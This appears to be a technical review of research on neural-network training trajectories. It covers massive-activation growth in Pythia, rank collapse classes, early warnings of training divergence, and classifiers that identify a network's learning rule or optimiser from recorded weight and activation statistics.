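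Haas and colleagues found that alignment depends little on width, as the theory predicts, even after about 2,000 batches. This seems to conflict with the result from Kosson and colleagues, but both can be true because the measurements differ. Haas and colleagues measured the total weight change since the start, relative to the largest effect that a change of that size could have. Kosson and colleagues measured single updates, relative to the combined size of all the entries in the update. Only the second measurement directly describes how fast a layer is changing at a given moment, so a researcher who wants to compare widths over a whole run needs to keep recording the relative change after the first few steps.

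## The shape of a trajectory over a whole run

Two runs can end with the same kurtosis even though it rose steadily in one and peaked early in the other, and only the whole series shows the difference. Researchers have fitted curves to such series, sorted runs by trajectory shape, and looked for early signs of how a run will end.

### Growth curves of massive activations

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed massive activations through the training of the nine Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model, up to step 143,000. The researchers passed ten text samples through at least 37 of these checkpoints per model and computed the max-to-median ratio of the residual stream after every layer. No layer had massive activations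 at the start. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

The ratio followed one of two shapes, depending mainly on the layer's depth. In most middle layers it kept rising until training stopped. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it usually rose quickly, peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. In the 16-layer model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio peaked early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 and rose throughout training in the other twelve. The division was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

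One formula with five parameters fits both shapes:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0 .$$

Here $t$ is the training step. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then more slowly, and the exponential eventually brings it back down. $A$ sets the height of the rise and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. A larger $\gamma$ makes the rise and decay happen sooner. $t_0$ sets how far along the curve the layer is when training begins, and $K$ is the level the curve approaches in the long run.

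The curve peaks where $x\ln x = 1/\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.0001$ and $t_0 = 1$, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 puts the peak at $x = 5.7$, which is about step 47,000. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 puts it at about step 285,000, roughly twice the length of the Pythia runs, so the recorded part of the curve only rises. A curve that rises and then falls may therefore come from the same process as one that only rises, at a different speed.

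The records can't show that the layers still rising at step 143,000 would ever peak. The fitting procedure required $\lambda$ to be positive, so every fitted curve eventually comes back down to $K$. For those layers, $K$ is an extrapolation.

### What a good fit proves

The fits had a mean $R^2$ of 0.984 over all 188 layers. $R^2$ is the share of a series' variation that a curve accounts for, and a high value is easy to reach when the series is smooth. A straight line fitted to $y = \sqrt t$ has an $R^2$ of 0.96, even though the curve is steepest at the start. The formula also has five adjustable numbers per layer, and some layers had only 27 data points.

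Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues compared their five-parameter formula with simpler ones, including a three-parameter curve that engineers use to describe how a damped system settles after a sudden push. The three-parameter curve had an average $R^2$ above 0.96 in six of the nine models, but only 0.63 in the model it fitted worst, where the five-parameter formula had 0.93. The extra parameters are therefore useful, but most of the models give little reason to prefer their formula in particular.

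The researchers also conclude that the pattern becomes more regular in larger models. This is uncertain because the paper has two lists with nearly the same scores, but the scores belong to different models in each. The lowest score, 0.9307, belongs to the 14-million-parameter model in one list and the 160-million-parameter model in the other.

All of these fits used the whole run. A harder test would be to fit the curve to the first half of training and predict the second half. The researchers instead estimated each layer's five parameters from the model's architecture and the layer's position. On layers left out of the estimation, the best $R^2$ was 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\lambda$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ sets the pace, architecture alone barely helped predict when a peak would come.

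The nine models share one training recipe, so the study can't show whether another optimiser would change the curves, but it does give a baseline for comparison. If someone trained a Pythia model with SOAP or Muon and recorded the same ratio, comparing $A$ and $\gamma$ would be more informative than comparing final values, because it would show whether outliers had grown less or just later.

### Four classes of rank trajectory

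Gowda and Mittal sorted runs by how the rank of their activations changed. They trained 4,084 small networks to reproduce a linear function from 32 examples, varying the depth, nonlinear function, skip connections, initial weights and optimiser. At selected epochs they computed each layer's stable rank and effective rank and kept the lowest value found in any layer. They counted a run as successful if its training loss ended below 0.001.

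| Class | Condition | Share of runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent high rank | Stable rank above 1.5 at every recording | 42.75% | 35.11% |
| Collapse and recovery | Stable rank falls to 1.5 or below, then ends above 1.5 and more than 0.1 above its minimum | 4.58% | 82.89% |
| Persistent low rank | Stable rank falls to 1.5 or below without such a recovery, but effective rank ends above 1.5 | 25.59% | 40.96% |
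| Destructive collapse | Lowest and final stable rank at most 1.05, final effective rank at most 1.5 | 27.08% | 0.90% |

The last class needs both measures because a low stable rank can be harmless. One image network ended training with a stable rank of 1.05 and an effective rank of 10.4 in its narrowest layer, and it classified 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One direction dominated the layer's activations, but they still varied along many weaker ones.

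The destructive class mostly identifies networks that began in a bad state and never left it, so "collapse" is a misleading name for most of what happened there. In a set of 6,804 runs with three random seeds, all 2,846 runs in this class already had a stable rank of 1.05 or less after the first training step. Half of the networks in that set started with weight matrices of rank one, and 54.4 per cent of these were in the class, compared with 29.3 per cent of those with standard initial weights. Skip connections made this outcome much rarer. Among the 4,084 runs, 43.62 per cent of the plain nonlinear networks were in the destructive class, compared with 8.51 per cent of those with skip connections.

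In some runs the low rank may have been a result of failure. All 152 runs in which the loss exploded belong to the destructive class, but when activations explode, a single direction usually dominates them, which lowers their rank. Gowda and Mittal acknowledge that these runs are not independent evidence that collapse comes before failure.

The raw success rates also mix the effect of the trajectory with the effects of the settings. Runs with persistent low rank succeeded slightly more often than those with persistent high rank, but after adjustment for architecture, depth, optimiser, nonlinear function and the rank of the target function, their odds of success were 0.29 times those of the high-rank runs.

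### Forecasting from the early part of a run

A run belongs to the collapse and recovery class only if its stable rank is above 1.5 at the last epoch. Nobody can assign the class until training is over and the loss is known, so the class's success rate of 82.89 per cent is not a forecast. Successful learning might itself cause the rank to recover. In the example that Gowda and Mittal show, the recovery came with a clear drop in the loss.

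They therefore ran a second test on 2,268 runs, using only the ranks recorded in the first 10, 25 or 50 per cent of training. They compared runs whose rank had fallen and begun to rise again with runs whose rank was still stuck near its minimum. After a quarter of training, 618 runs were recovering and 930 were stuck. Eventually, 35.8 per cent of the recovering runs succeeded, compared with 4.9 per cent of the stuck runs. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 10.60 times as high in the recovering group. This ratio was 6.33 after 10 per cent of training and 12.11 after half.

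This forecast has modest predictive value, since nearly two thirds of the recovering runs still failed. It is most useful for spotting runs that are likely to fail. The result held across 20 combinations of thresholds, with the odds ratio at the 25 per cent mark staying between 7.35 and 15.71.

The comparison doesn't adjust for each run's settings, which the experimenter knows before training begins. A related analysis, which suggests how much this matters, measured the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. This probability was 0.946 with the settings alone and 0.966 with the trajectory class added, even though the class used the final epoch. Nobody has reported the corresponding figure for the early classes, and the experiments with OUI in reinforcement learning also didn't establish how much early measurements add to the settings.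 Rank trajectories could be more useful when the settings are lost, since final ranks alone gave 0.774, but that figure also comes from completed runs.

### An optimiser comparison at one learning rate

Adam did far better than SGD in these experiments. With the other factors held equal, the odds of success were 0.0015 times as high with plain SGD as with Adam, and 0.0057 times as high with SGD with momentum. Gowda and Mittal used an untuned learning rate of 0.001 for all three optimisers.

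That choice could account for much of the gap. The main runs lasted 1,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam can move a weight by about 1 in that time if its gradient keeps the same sign, while plain SGD moves a weight with a constant gradient of 0.01 by only 0.01. Many of the SGD runs may have been unfinished, so the experiment can't show how a well-tuned SGD run differs from a well-tuned Adam run. It also measures which runs succeed, not which rank trajectory an optimiser produces.

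### Weaker results on images

The classes worked less well on CIFAR-10, where Gowda and Mittal trained 306 networks. Among plain networks without convolutions, those whose rank recovered still had a lower training loss (0.84) than those whose rank stayed low (2.01). But among 192 plain convolutional networks, all 18 with persistently high rank failed, while many with low rank trained well. The 18 failed networks had 32 layers and a sine nonlinearity, and were trained with SGD. Their gradients had shrunk to zero, and their rank stayed high because they never learned anything.

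All 41 convolutional networks in the destructive class performed at chance level. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the researchers chose the effective-rank threshold using the same 192 runs.

In 48 image transformers, collapse followed by recovery was no longer the best sign of eventual success. Of the 31 networks that had not collapsed by a quarter of the way through training, 28 (90.3 per cent) eventually succeeded, compared with 11 of the 15 that had collapsed and begun to recover. The other two had collapsed and remained stuck, and both failed. The odds ratio for success between recovering and stuck networks was 12.78, close to the earlier result, but it would have been 2.6 if one of the two stuck networks had succeeded. Interpreting a rank trajectory therefore requires comparing it with runs of the same architecture.

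### Finding phases with a hidden Markov model

Gowda and Mittal chose their classes and thresholds by hand. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a hidden Markov model to find the phases of training. The model treats each checkpoint as belonging to one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values for the recorded statistics, and estimates how likely training is to move from one state to another.

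Hu and colleagues used 14 statistics of the weights, including their norms, means and variances and the singular values of the weight matrices, but no activations. They trained each network with 40 random seeds, put each statistic on a common scale within each run, and fitted one model to the resulting series. They held out a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states, using a criterion that penalises complicated models. The result is a map of states and the paths between them.

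One task was addition modulo 113, which a small transformer first memorises and only much later learns to do for new numbers, a delay called grokking. All the runs began in the same state and reached a low loss in another, but some went directly and others passed through one or two extra states. The direct path had a moderate drop in the norm of the weights, of 1.68 standard deviations, while the two slower paths began with drops of 0.59 and 2.08 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues call a state a "detour" if some runs skip it and time spent in it is associated with slower learning.

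Whether the path forked depended on the training set-up. A standard ResNet-18 followed the same path on CIFAR-100 with every seed. After the researchers removed its normalisation layers and skip connections, the path split near the start. Runs on one branch took about 3,500 steps on average to reach the target accuracy, and runs on the other took about 7,300. When the researchers added normalisation to the transformer and reduced the batch size, it learned modular addition about 30 times faster and the fork disappeared.

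A linear formula used the share of time each run spent in each state to predict when that run would reach the target accuracy. $R^2$ was 0.977 for modular addition and 0.905 for the altered ResNet-18, but only 0.094 for the standard ResNet-18, whose runs all took the same path. Hu and colleagues point out that this is not forecasting, since the shares come from the whole run. The high $R^2$ values may also be partly a result of arithmetic. If runs have a fixed length and one state contains the checkpoints after learning, a run that learns late must spend less time in that state.

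The method needs only a few numbers per checkpoint, so it could also use hidden-unit statistics such as kurtosis or participation ratio. But runs with identical settings forked onto visibly different paths. If someone used these statistics to identify a training method, a difference between one Adam run and one SGD run could come from the random seed rather than the optimizer.

### Kurtosis before a failed run

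Activations can give early warning of failure when a network is trained with 8-bit numbers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues, 2025) used these numbers for all the matrix multiplications inside a transformer's blocks, including those in attention. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so a few very large activations can make training fail.

The researchers tracked uncentred kurtosis, computed for each token and then averaged over tokens and layers. (The paper's formula divides by the variance of the squared activations, which would make the result fall as outliers grow. It is probably a misprint of He and colleagues' version.) In one failed run, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values, the vectors used in attention, departed from its usual slow growth after about 3 billion training tokens. The size of the gradient began to spike at about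 12 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion.

A warning 12 billion tokens ahead would save a lot of computation, but the evidence only compares one failed run with one successful run. The researchers identified the abnormal growth after they knew the outcome. They did not set an alarm threshold in advance, and they report no false-alarm rate.

High kurtosis alone is not enough to signal a training problem. A Llama-style model trained with 16-bit numbers had kurtosis up to orders of magnitude higher in some places than the researchers' own design, yet its loss progressed just as well. A value that is harmless in one number format can be dangerous in another.

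A run that starts smoothly can also diverge later. One of the designs that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested got through the long phase of constant learning rate, then diverged after the rate began to fall, about 42 billion tokens into training. The timing of divergence also depends on model size. With 8-bit attention, a Llama-style model diverged after 0.7 billion tokens at 390 million parameters and after 6.6 billion tokens at 8 billion parameters, so a large model that has outlasted a small one may still fail.

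### Counting false alarms

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) counted false alarms. They trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, a task in which the loss sometimes jumps. They set the alarm thresholds on 16 runs and tested them on 16 others, which contained 23 jumps.

A measure of the loss curve's roughness, which compares its step-to-step changes with its overall variation, gave advance warning of all 23 jumps, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. The largest attention logit, a raw attention score before softmax, gave warning of only 4, with 1.70 false alarms per 10,000 steps. None of the rules used the kurtosis of hidden units, so the false-alarm rate of a kurtosis-based rule is unknown.

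Even the successful rule would produce about 35 false alarms in a run as long as Pythia's if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers an extra checkpoint, but not if it stops training.

Thresholds may also fail to carry over from one problem to another. Earlier work found that language models trained with too high a learning rate diverge when the largest attention logit reaches about 4,000. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* found that models trained on noisy data diverge at about 1,800, so an alarm set at 4,000 would miss those failures.

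A detector can also look better than it is if the changes it is tested on always come at the same step. Karlov and Kravatskiy tried to detect changes to training, such as freezing some layers, from the norm of the weights. Their main statistic estimates how many independent quantities drive a series. It detected 27 of 28 changes with no false alarms when the change always came at the same step, but when the timing varied it detected only 19 of 30 and raised alarms in 5 of 10 unchanged runs. The average absolute difference between consecutive recorded norms detected all 30, with no false alarms.

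### When rank rises as a model gets worse

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) is the strictest test of whether an activation statistic can be used to detect damage to a model. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ordinary instructions and also in ways meant to damage it, such as training it repeatedly on the same eight examples. In that run, loss on unseen text rose to 4.43, compared with 2.53 after normal fine-tuning. The effective rank ($e^H$) of the last layer also rose, to 329 compared with 175, so a monitor that treats falling rank as the sign of damage would have rated the worst model as the healthiest.

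Whether effective rank rose or fell could depend on the formula. With a learning rate 15 times too high, the effective rank based on singular values fell in all three seeds when Wang subtracted the mean activation first, but rose in two of them without that subtraction.

Massive activations can also make a healthy layer look collapsed. In a middle layer of the original, undamaged model, one direction held 99.5 per cent of the variance, which implies a stable rank of about 1.005. This is below the limit of 1.05 in Gowda and Mittal's definition of destructive collapse, and only the definition's second condition, on effective rank, would prevent the layer from being classed as collapsed. Rescaling each token's activations to the same length raised the layer's $e^H$ from 1.06 to 309.

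For the alarm test, Wang trained a healthy model for 300 steps with each of three seeds, then continued training each model in four ways, one healthy and three harmful. Wang set the alarm levels using the healthy runs of two seeds and tested them on the third, rotating the seeds. The monitor tracked rises and falls in five statistics. It detected all nine harmful runs within 60 steps, but it gave earlier warning than the loss on unseen text in only one, by 10 steps. It also raised a false alarm in all three healthy runs.

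The false alarms arose largely because healthy runs with different seeds settled at slightly different ranks, and these differences were larger than the fluctuations within a run. Measuring each run against its own value at step 300 removed one of the three false alarms. Each threshold was set from only two healthy runs, too few to achieve a low false-alarm rate.

The direction of the change was more useful than its timing. Repeated data made the centred effective rank rise sharply, while in the other two kinds of harmful run a fall triggered the monitor's first rank alarms. The loss on unseen text rose in all three cases, so it could not distinguish them.

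## Identifying the learning rule from recorded statistics

Nayebi and colleagues ran the largest test of inferring a network's training method from its recorded statistics. They trained 1,056 networks with four learning rules, recorded summary statistics of each layer during training, and tested whether a classifier could identify the rule from those statistics alone.

### A question from neuroscience

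Brains learn by changing the strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons, but nobody knows what rule governs these changes. One old proposal is Hebbian learning, in which a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Other proposals are closer to backpropagation. To choose between them, neuroscientists need to know which measurements would differ from rule to rule.

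Two earlier studies show how hard it is to identify a learning rule from recorded activity. Lim and colleagues (2015) compared how neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, responded to new and familiar images. They used the difference to infer the firing rates at which synapses strengthen or weaken. But they assumed a Hebbian-style rule and a particular kind of recurrent network, so they estimated the settings of one rule rather than choosing between rules. Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020), in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, compared several rules with recordings from the same area in adult macaques. Time-averaged activity was not enough to distinguish many of the rules, even when the architecture was fixed.

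Recordings from adult brains show only the result of learning. Nayebi and colleagues therefore simulated an experiment that neuroscientists would like to run, in which the experimenter knows the learning rule and takes measurements throughout learning.

### Four rules in 22 settings

The researchers trained networks on four tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, recognising spoken words in background noise, and SimCLR, in which a network learns from unlabelled ImageNet photographs by matching altered versions of the same picture. They used six architectures (four ResNets and two versions of AlexNet, an older image network) for every task except CIFAR-10, for which they used four smaller networks. That makes $3\times6+4=22$ combinations of task and architecture. Each combination had 12 settings, from three batch sizes, two random seeds for the initial weights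 and two for the order of the data. With four learning rules, this gives $22\times12\times4=1{,}056$ training runs.

Two of the rules were SGD with momentum and Adam, both using backpropagation. The third was feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. The fourth, information alignment, also has separate feedback weights, but updates them during training using a Hebbian term and stabilizing terms.

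A simplified version shows how Hebbian updates can help. Suppose a layer computes $y=Wx$, and its feedback matrix $B$ changes by

$$\Delta B = \alpha\,(x\,y^\top - \lambda B),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ makes the weights decay. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $xy^\top = xx^\top W^\top$ is $W^\top$. The feedback matrix therefore settles at $W^\top/\lambda$, which sends errors in the same direction as backpropagation. No synapse has to copy the strength of another, since each update uses only the activity at the two ends of a connection.

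The learning rates matter for interpreting the results. The table gives the base rates that Nayebi and colleagues used with batches of 256.

| Learning rule | Route of the error signal | Rate, ResNets | Rate, CIFAR-10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | Transposed forward weights | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Adam | Transposed forward weights | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Feedback alignment | Fixed random weights | 0.001 | 0.001 |
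| Information alignment | Learned feedback weights | 0.125 | 0.01 |

The feedback alignment networks also used Adam to turn error signals into weight changes. A classifier that tells feedback alignment from information alignment could therefore be detecting Adam or the learning rate instead of the feedback weights. The fairest tests of whether a classifier can detect the feedback weights compare feedback alignment with Adam, and information alignment with SGD.

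### From 45 statistics to 24

For each layer, the researchers computed the seven statistics listed earlier for the raw values, absolute values and squares of both the weights and the activations. This gives $2\times3\times7=42$ statistics per layer.

The other three describe how a layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Neuroscientists can measure something similar by stimulating one neuron and recording another. Computing the response of every output unit separately would have taken too long, so the researchers summed the outputs and took the mean response, again in raw, absolute and squared form. This measure is close to a weight statistic, because in a linear layer the response of the summed outputs to an input is the sum of that input's outgoing weights.

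Dropping the statistics that diverged left 24 of the 45: 13 for weights, 8 for activations and 3 for layer-wise change. None of these measured skew or kurtosis, so the experiment can't show whether kurtosis, which Adam raises strongly in many transformers, would help a classifier.

Some of the 24 statistics are also redundant. A list of numbers has the same norm as the list of their absolute values, but the two norms count as separate statistics, for both weights and activations.

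With 21 checkpoints per run, each layer yielded $24\times21=504$ numbers. The classifier received these numbers and a label that placed the layer in the first, middle or last third of the network, but not the architecture, task or loss function.

### Three classifiers

The simplest classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes sums of the 504 numbers using fixed weights and compares the totals. The second was a small neural network that slid filters along the trajectories. The third was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the norm of the weights at epoch 40 was above some value.

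The researchers trained the classifiers on three quarters of the examples and tested them on the rest, using ten random splits. They tuned each classifier's settings by cross-validation within the training portion. The table shows the percentage of test examples from each learning rule that the classifiers labelled correctly when given all 24 statistics. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

| True rule | Linear SVM | Neural network | Random forest |
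|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 48.5 | 50.8 | 99.8 |
| Adam | 41.9 | 58.2 | 99.5 |
| Feedback alignment | 53.0 | 71.3 | 99.9 |
| Information alignment | 77.3 | 63.1 | 99.4 |

The random forest made almost no mistakes. The neural network confused Adam and SGD most often, labelling 21.0 per cent of the layers trained with Adam as SGD and 26.4 per cent of those trained with SGD as Adam. The SVM's largest single error was labelling 30.1 per cent of Adam's layers as information alignment, but when errors in both directions are averaged, Adam and SGD were also the pair it confused most.

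Nayebi and colleagues suggest that the route of the error signal, which changes the direction of each update, is easier to detect in the recorded statistics than how an optimiser sets step sizes. The results also reduce the concern that the classifiers mainly detected the learning rate. If they had, Adam and SGD should have been easy to separate, because their rates differed by a factor of at least ten in every setting.

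These percentages assume that all four rules are equally common. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the networks someone wants to identify used Adam and 10 per cent used SGD. When the neural network labels a layer as SGD, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.508}{0.1\times0.508+0.9\times0.210}=0.21 .$$

The random forest, with its much lower error rates, would still be right about 96 per cent of the time.

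### Why the activations needed a nonlinear classifier

The random forest identified the learning rule about equally well from weights, activations or layer-wise changes alone. The SVM did worst with activations, both for all four rules together and for every pair of rules.

For example, suppose a statistic is 2 under information alignment and 4 under SGD in one architecture, but 6 and 8 in another. SGD gives the higher value within each architecture, but no single threshold separates the rules across both, because the SGD value in the first architecture is lower than the information alignment value in the second. A decision tree can label all four values correctly by using three thresholds.

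However, the tree's thresholds would be of little use for a third architecture with values of 3 and 5. High accuracy from a random forest can mean that the learning rule affects the statistics in a similar way across networks, or that the forest has stored a separate answer for each kind of network in its training data. Which explanation applies depends on how much the test networks differ from the training networks.

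### Layers of one network in both training and test sets

The main test in Nayebi and colleagues' experiment was easier than one might expect from its 1,056 networks. Each example was one layer, not a whole network, so there were 20,736 examples, or about 20 per network. If the random split divided layers, about three quarters of the other layers in a test layer's network were in the training set.

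The size of the test sets suggests that the examples were split by layer rather than by network. Every test set had exactly 1,296 examples of each rule, a quarter of the 5,184 available. Splitting by layer gives this number automatically. Assigning whole networks to the training or test set would rarely give it, because the networks differ in depth.

Layers of the same run share their data, batch size and learning-rate schedule, so a forest could identify the rule partly by matching a layer to labelled layers from the same run. Even a split by network would leave nearly identical runs on both sides, since each run had three others that differed only in their random seeds. The 99 per cent accuracy therefore applies when someone already has labelled records from such runs. Nayebi and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone could repeat the test with related runs kept on the same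 side of the split.

### New architectures, training orders and tasks

The researchers also ran harder tests that removed every example of one kind from the training set. When they removed one of the ten architectures, the random forest did not do much worse on it than in the main test. This held with weights alone or activations alone, but less consistently with layer-wise changes or with the SVM. It is the study's best evidence that learning rules leave a trace that generalises beyond the particular runs used for training.

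The researchers did not remove a whole family of architectures from the training set at once, though. When ResNet-18 was the test case, the training set still contained a variant of ResNet-18 and two versions of ResNet-34.

Accuracy also held up with one of the six combinations of batch size and data order removed from the training set. This test is weaker still, because the training set always included the same batch size with the other data order.

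The classifiers transferred worst to new tasks. Among these, they did best on ImageNet classification and speech recognition, even though one uses images and the other sound. They did worst on SimCLR, which has a different kind of loss, and on CIFAR-10, where the architectures were also new. A classifier trained on supervised networks may therefore be unreliable for a self-supervised one, even if the two share an architecture and a set of images.

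### Task performance, learning rate and scale

Learning rules differ in how well they train a network, so a classifier that appears to identify the rule might only be detecting how well the network performs. A reviewer of the paper by Nayebi and colleagues raised this objection in the public conference reviews. The researchers replied that accuracy overlapped widely across all the rules except feedback alignment, and that architecture affected accuracy more than the learning rule did.

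They also tested the objection directly by comparing SGD with information alignment in the four ResNets, where the two rules reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. Classifiers still separated the rules easily with any of the three kinds of measurement. Because the two rules also had the same base learning rates, this is the strongest evidence that the route of the error signal itself affects the statistics. The comparison doesn't cover feedback alignment, which performed worse. The reviewer had suggested a stricter test, using checkpoints at which all networks had exactly the same error, but the published paper doesn't include it.

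The same reviewer asked whether a classifier would still work with different learning rates. The researchers answered that they had varied the learning rates widely. However, they used only one rate for each combination of rule, architecture and batch size. The experiments on outlier units showed that a higher learning rate can change a statistic as much as a different optimiser does, so the question remains open.

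To test whether the shape of the trajectories mattered or only the typical size of the numbers, the researchers averaged each statistic over the whole run and retrained the classifiers. The SVM did worse with every kind of measurement. The random forest also did worse with activations and layer-wise changes, but its performance fell far less with weights. A random forest could therefore identify the rule almost as well from averaged weights as from their full trajectories, whereas averaging activations loses information carried by their changes over time.

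### Which statistics mattered most

A random forest gives each statistic an importance score based on how much the questions about that statistic reduce the mixture of rules. The usual measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples with rule $k$. For four equally common rules, it is 0.75. If one question separates all the feedback alignment layers from the rest, those layers have an impurity of 0 and the other three quarters have an impurity of 2/3, so the weighted average falls to 0.5. This decrease of 0.25 counts towards the importance score of the statistic used in the question.

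In the forest that Nayebi and colleagues trained on all the statistics, the median of the weights had the highest importance. The norms ranked first among the activation statistics, and the layer's position in the network came last. The researchers warn against relying on these scores, because Gini importance favours statistics with many possible values. The layer's position may have scored low because it was recorded as yes-or-no labels for each third of the network, while a trajectory can be split at thousands of possible thresholds.

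Duplicate statistics also distort the importance scores. The two norms of the activations are identical, so the trees can use either one for the same question, and the importance is divided between them. Shuffling one statistic at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy would avoid the bias towards many-valued statistics, but it would still understate the importance of duplicates, because the forest could use the unshuffled copy. Shuffling related statistics together would be a better test.

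When a reviewer asked why the median weight should differ between learning rules, the researchers had no explanation. They had chosen their statistics partly because theory shows that unit averages are informative in single-layer networks, but no theory yet predicts which statistics are best for deep networks.

### Recording only part of training

Neuroscientists can rarely record throughout learning, so the researchers tested shorter records. They took samples 5, 15 or 25 epochs apart, starting at a random point in each run. For the same number of samples, wider spacing gave higher accuracy. At 25 epochs apart, far fewer samples were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of 21. Weights gave the best accuracy overall when there were few samples, and activations matched them when there were more.

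Widely spaced samples probably work better because they cover more of training. Four samples taken 5 epochs apart span 15 epochs, while four taken 25 epochs apart span 75. On all the tasks except CIFAR-10, the learning rate fell by 90 per cent at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The widely spaced samples always spanned at least two of these drops, while the closely spaced ones often spanned none. How the statistics respond to a drop could help identify a rule, although the experiment did not test this.

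The classifiers also transferred poorly between stages of training. The forest was less accurate when trained on the first third of each run and tested on another third, or the reverse. The middle and last thirds resembled each other more. The SVM often did no better than chance. The three thirds also roughly match different learning rates, so a classifier trained on one stage may do poorly on a later one both because the network's state is different and because it changes more slowly. Identifying a rule from a short record would require training the classifier on records from the same stage.

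### Noise and missing units

In the last test, the researchers added random noise to the measurements and removed units. They compared only feedback alignment and information alignment, and only in ResNet-18, on ImageNet and SimCLR. In an article for the Stanford AI Lab, Nayebi explained that they chose these two rules because they differ sharply in concept: information alignment changes its feedback weights, while feedback alignment keeps them fixed. If a classifier could not separate even these two from poor measurements, it would be unlikely to detect subtler differences.

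The table gives the random forest's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50.

| Units measured | Noise (standard deviation) | Weights | Activations | Layer-wise change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 89 | 86 | 95 |
| All | 10 | 70 | 77 | 88 |
| 0.003% | 0 | 74 | 84 | 44 |
| 0.003% | 10 | 52 | 82 | 48 |

Activations were the least informative of the three when measurements were complete and exact, but by far the most informative when very few units were measured, and noise barely reduced their usefulness. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that recordings from several hundred neurons, spread over the course of learning, may be a good way to identify learning rules.

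The evidence that activations tolerate missing units best is stronger than the evidence that they tolerate noise best. The researchers added noise of the same absolute size to all three measurements, but weights are usually much smaller than activations. Under a common initialisation, the weights in the last layers of ResNet-18 start with a standard deviation of about 0.02, and the smallest amount of added noise, 0.5, is about 25 times that. Activations are often around 1, so the same noise disturbs them much less. Scaling the noise to each measurement's own variation would make the comparison fairer. The rows without noise avoid this problem, and activations also lost the least there when units were missing.

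A more serious limit is that the test involved only four trained networks, one for each combination of rule and task, because the researchers used one batch size and one pair of random seeds. Each task had only one run per rule, so the effect of the rule can't be separated from other differences between the two runs. The feedback alignment networks also used Adam, at a much lower learning rate. The test shows that sparse activation records can distinguish these runs, but not that the feedback weights caused the differences.

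With complete, exact activations from the same four networks, the SVM reached 88 per cent, slightly better than the forest. This helps explain its earlier failure. Activations seem hard to separate linearly when the architecture and task vary, but much easier when both are nearly fixed. A neuroscientist who studies one brain area and one task would be closer to the easier case.

### Predicting training choices from weights alone

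Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, studied a related problem with many more networks but without using activations. They trained 16,000 small image networks on five data sets, randomly choosing the optimiser (Adam, RMSProp or SGD with momentum), learning rate, batch size, nonlinear function and initial weights. They then trained classifiers to recover these choices from the networks' weights.

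Their design avoids two weaknesses of the experiment on learning rules. The test set came from separate training runs, so no network appeared in both the training and test sets. Every optimiser also used the same range of learning rates, so the rate alone was not enough to identify a run's optimiser.

For one group of 3,000 networks with a fixed architecture, the researchers computed 16 statistics for each type of weight in each layer, or 480 per network. These were the mean, variance, skew and five percentiles of both the weights and the differences between neighbouring weights. A linear SVM using these statistics identified the optimiser almost as well as a deep classifier that read all 92,868 weights. Accuracy fell when the SVM used only 16 statistics computed over the pooled weights of all layers. Much of the evidence therefore lies in how layers differ, which supports recording each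 layer separately. The deep classifier recovered every training choice fairly well except batch size.

A second set of classifiers were given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 per cent of a typical network, and no information about the architecture. They still did better than chance for most choices. The initialisation method was especially easy to detect, even at the end of training.

For the SVM, most of the evidence about the optimiser was in the biases of the convolutional layers. Eilertsen and colleagues do not explain why, but the networks' design suggests a reason. A normalisation step after each layer subtracted the mean, which cancels any constant that a bias adds. The gradient for such a bias would be zero in exact arithmetic, and in practice it consists of tiny rounding errors. SGD barely responds to gradients that small, but Adam divides them by their own typical size, so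 it can move the biases much further. Every bias started at zero, so its final value would show how the optimiser treats these rounding errors.

If this explanation is right, normalisation would remove the trace from the activations. Weights can therefore reveal the optimiser through details that don't affect what the network computes. But biases are not the only evidence, because accuracy hardly changed in a preliminary experiment when the researchers removed the biases and normalisation weights before testing their deep classifiers.

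Both groups point out that such methods could threaten privacy, because a company that releases a trained model may also reveal how it trained the model. The classifiers of Eilertsen and colleagues identified the training data set as well as the optimiser.

### Transformers and Muon

Both classification studies date from 2020 and used mainly image networks. No one appears to have repeated them with transformers or the Muon optimizer. The existing forest classifier would assign a network trained with Muon to one of the four learning rules it was trained to recognise.

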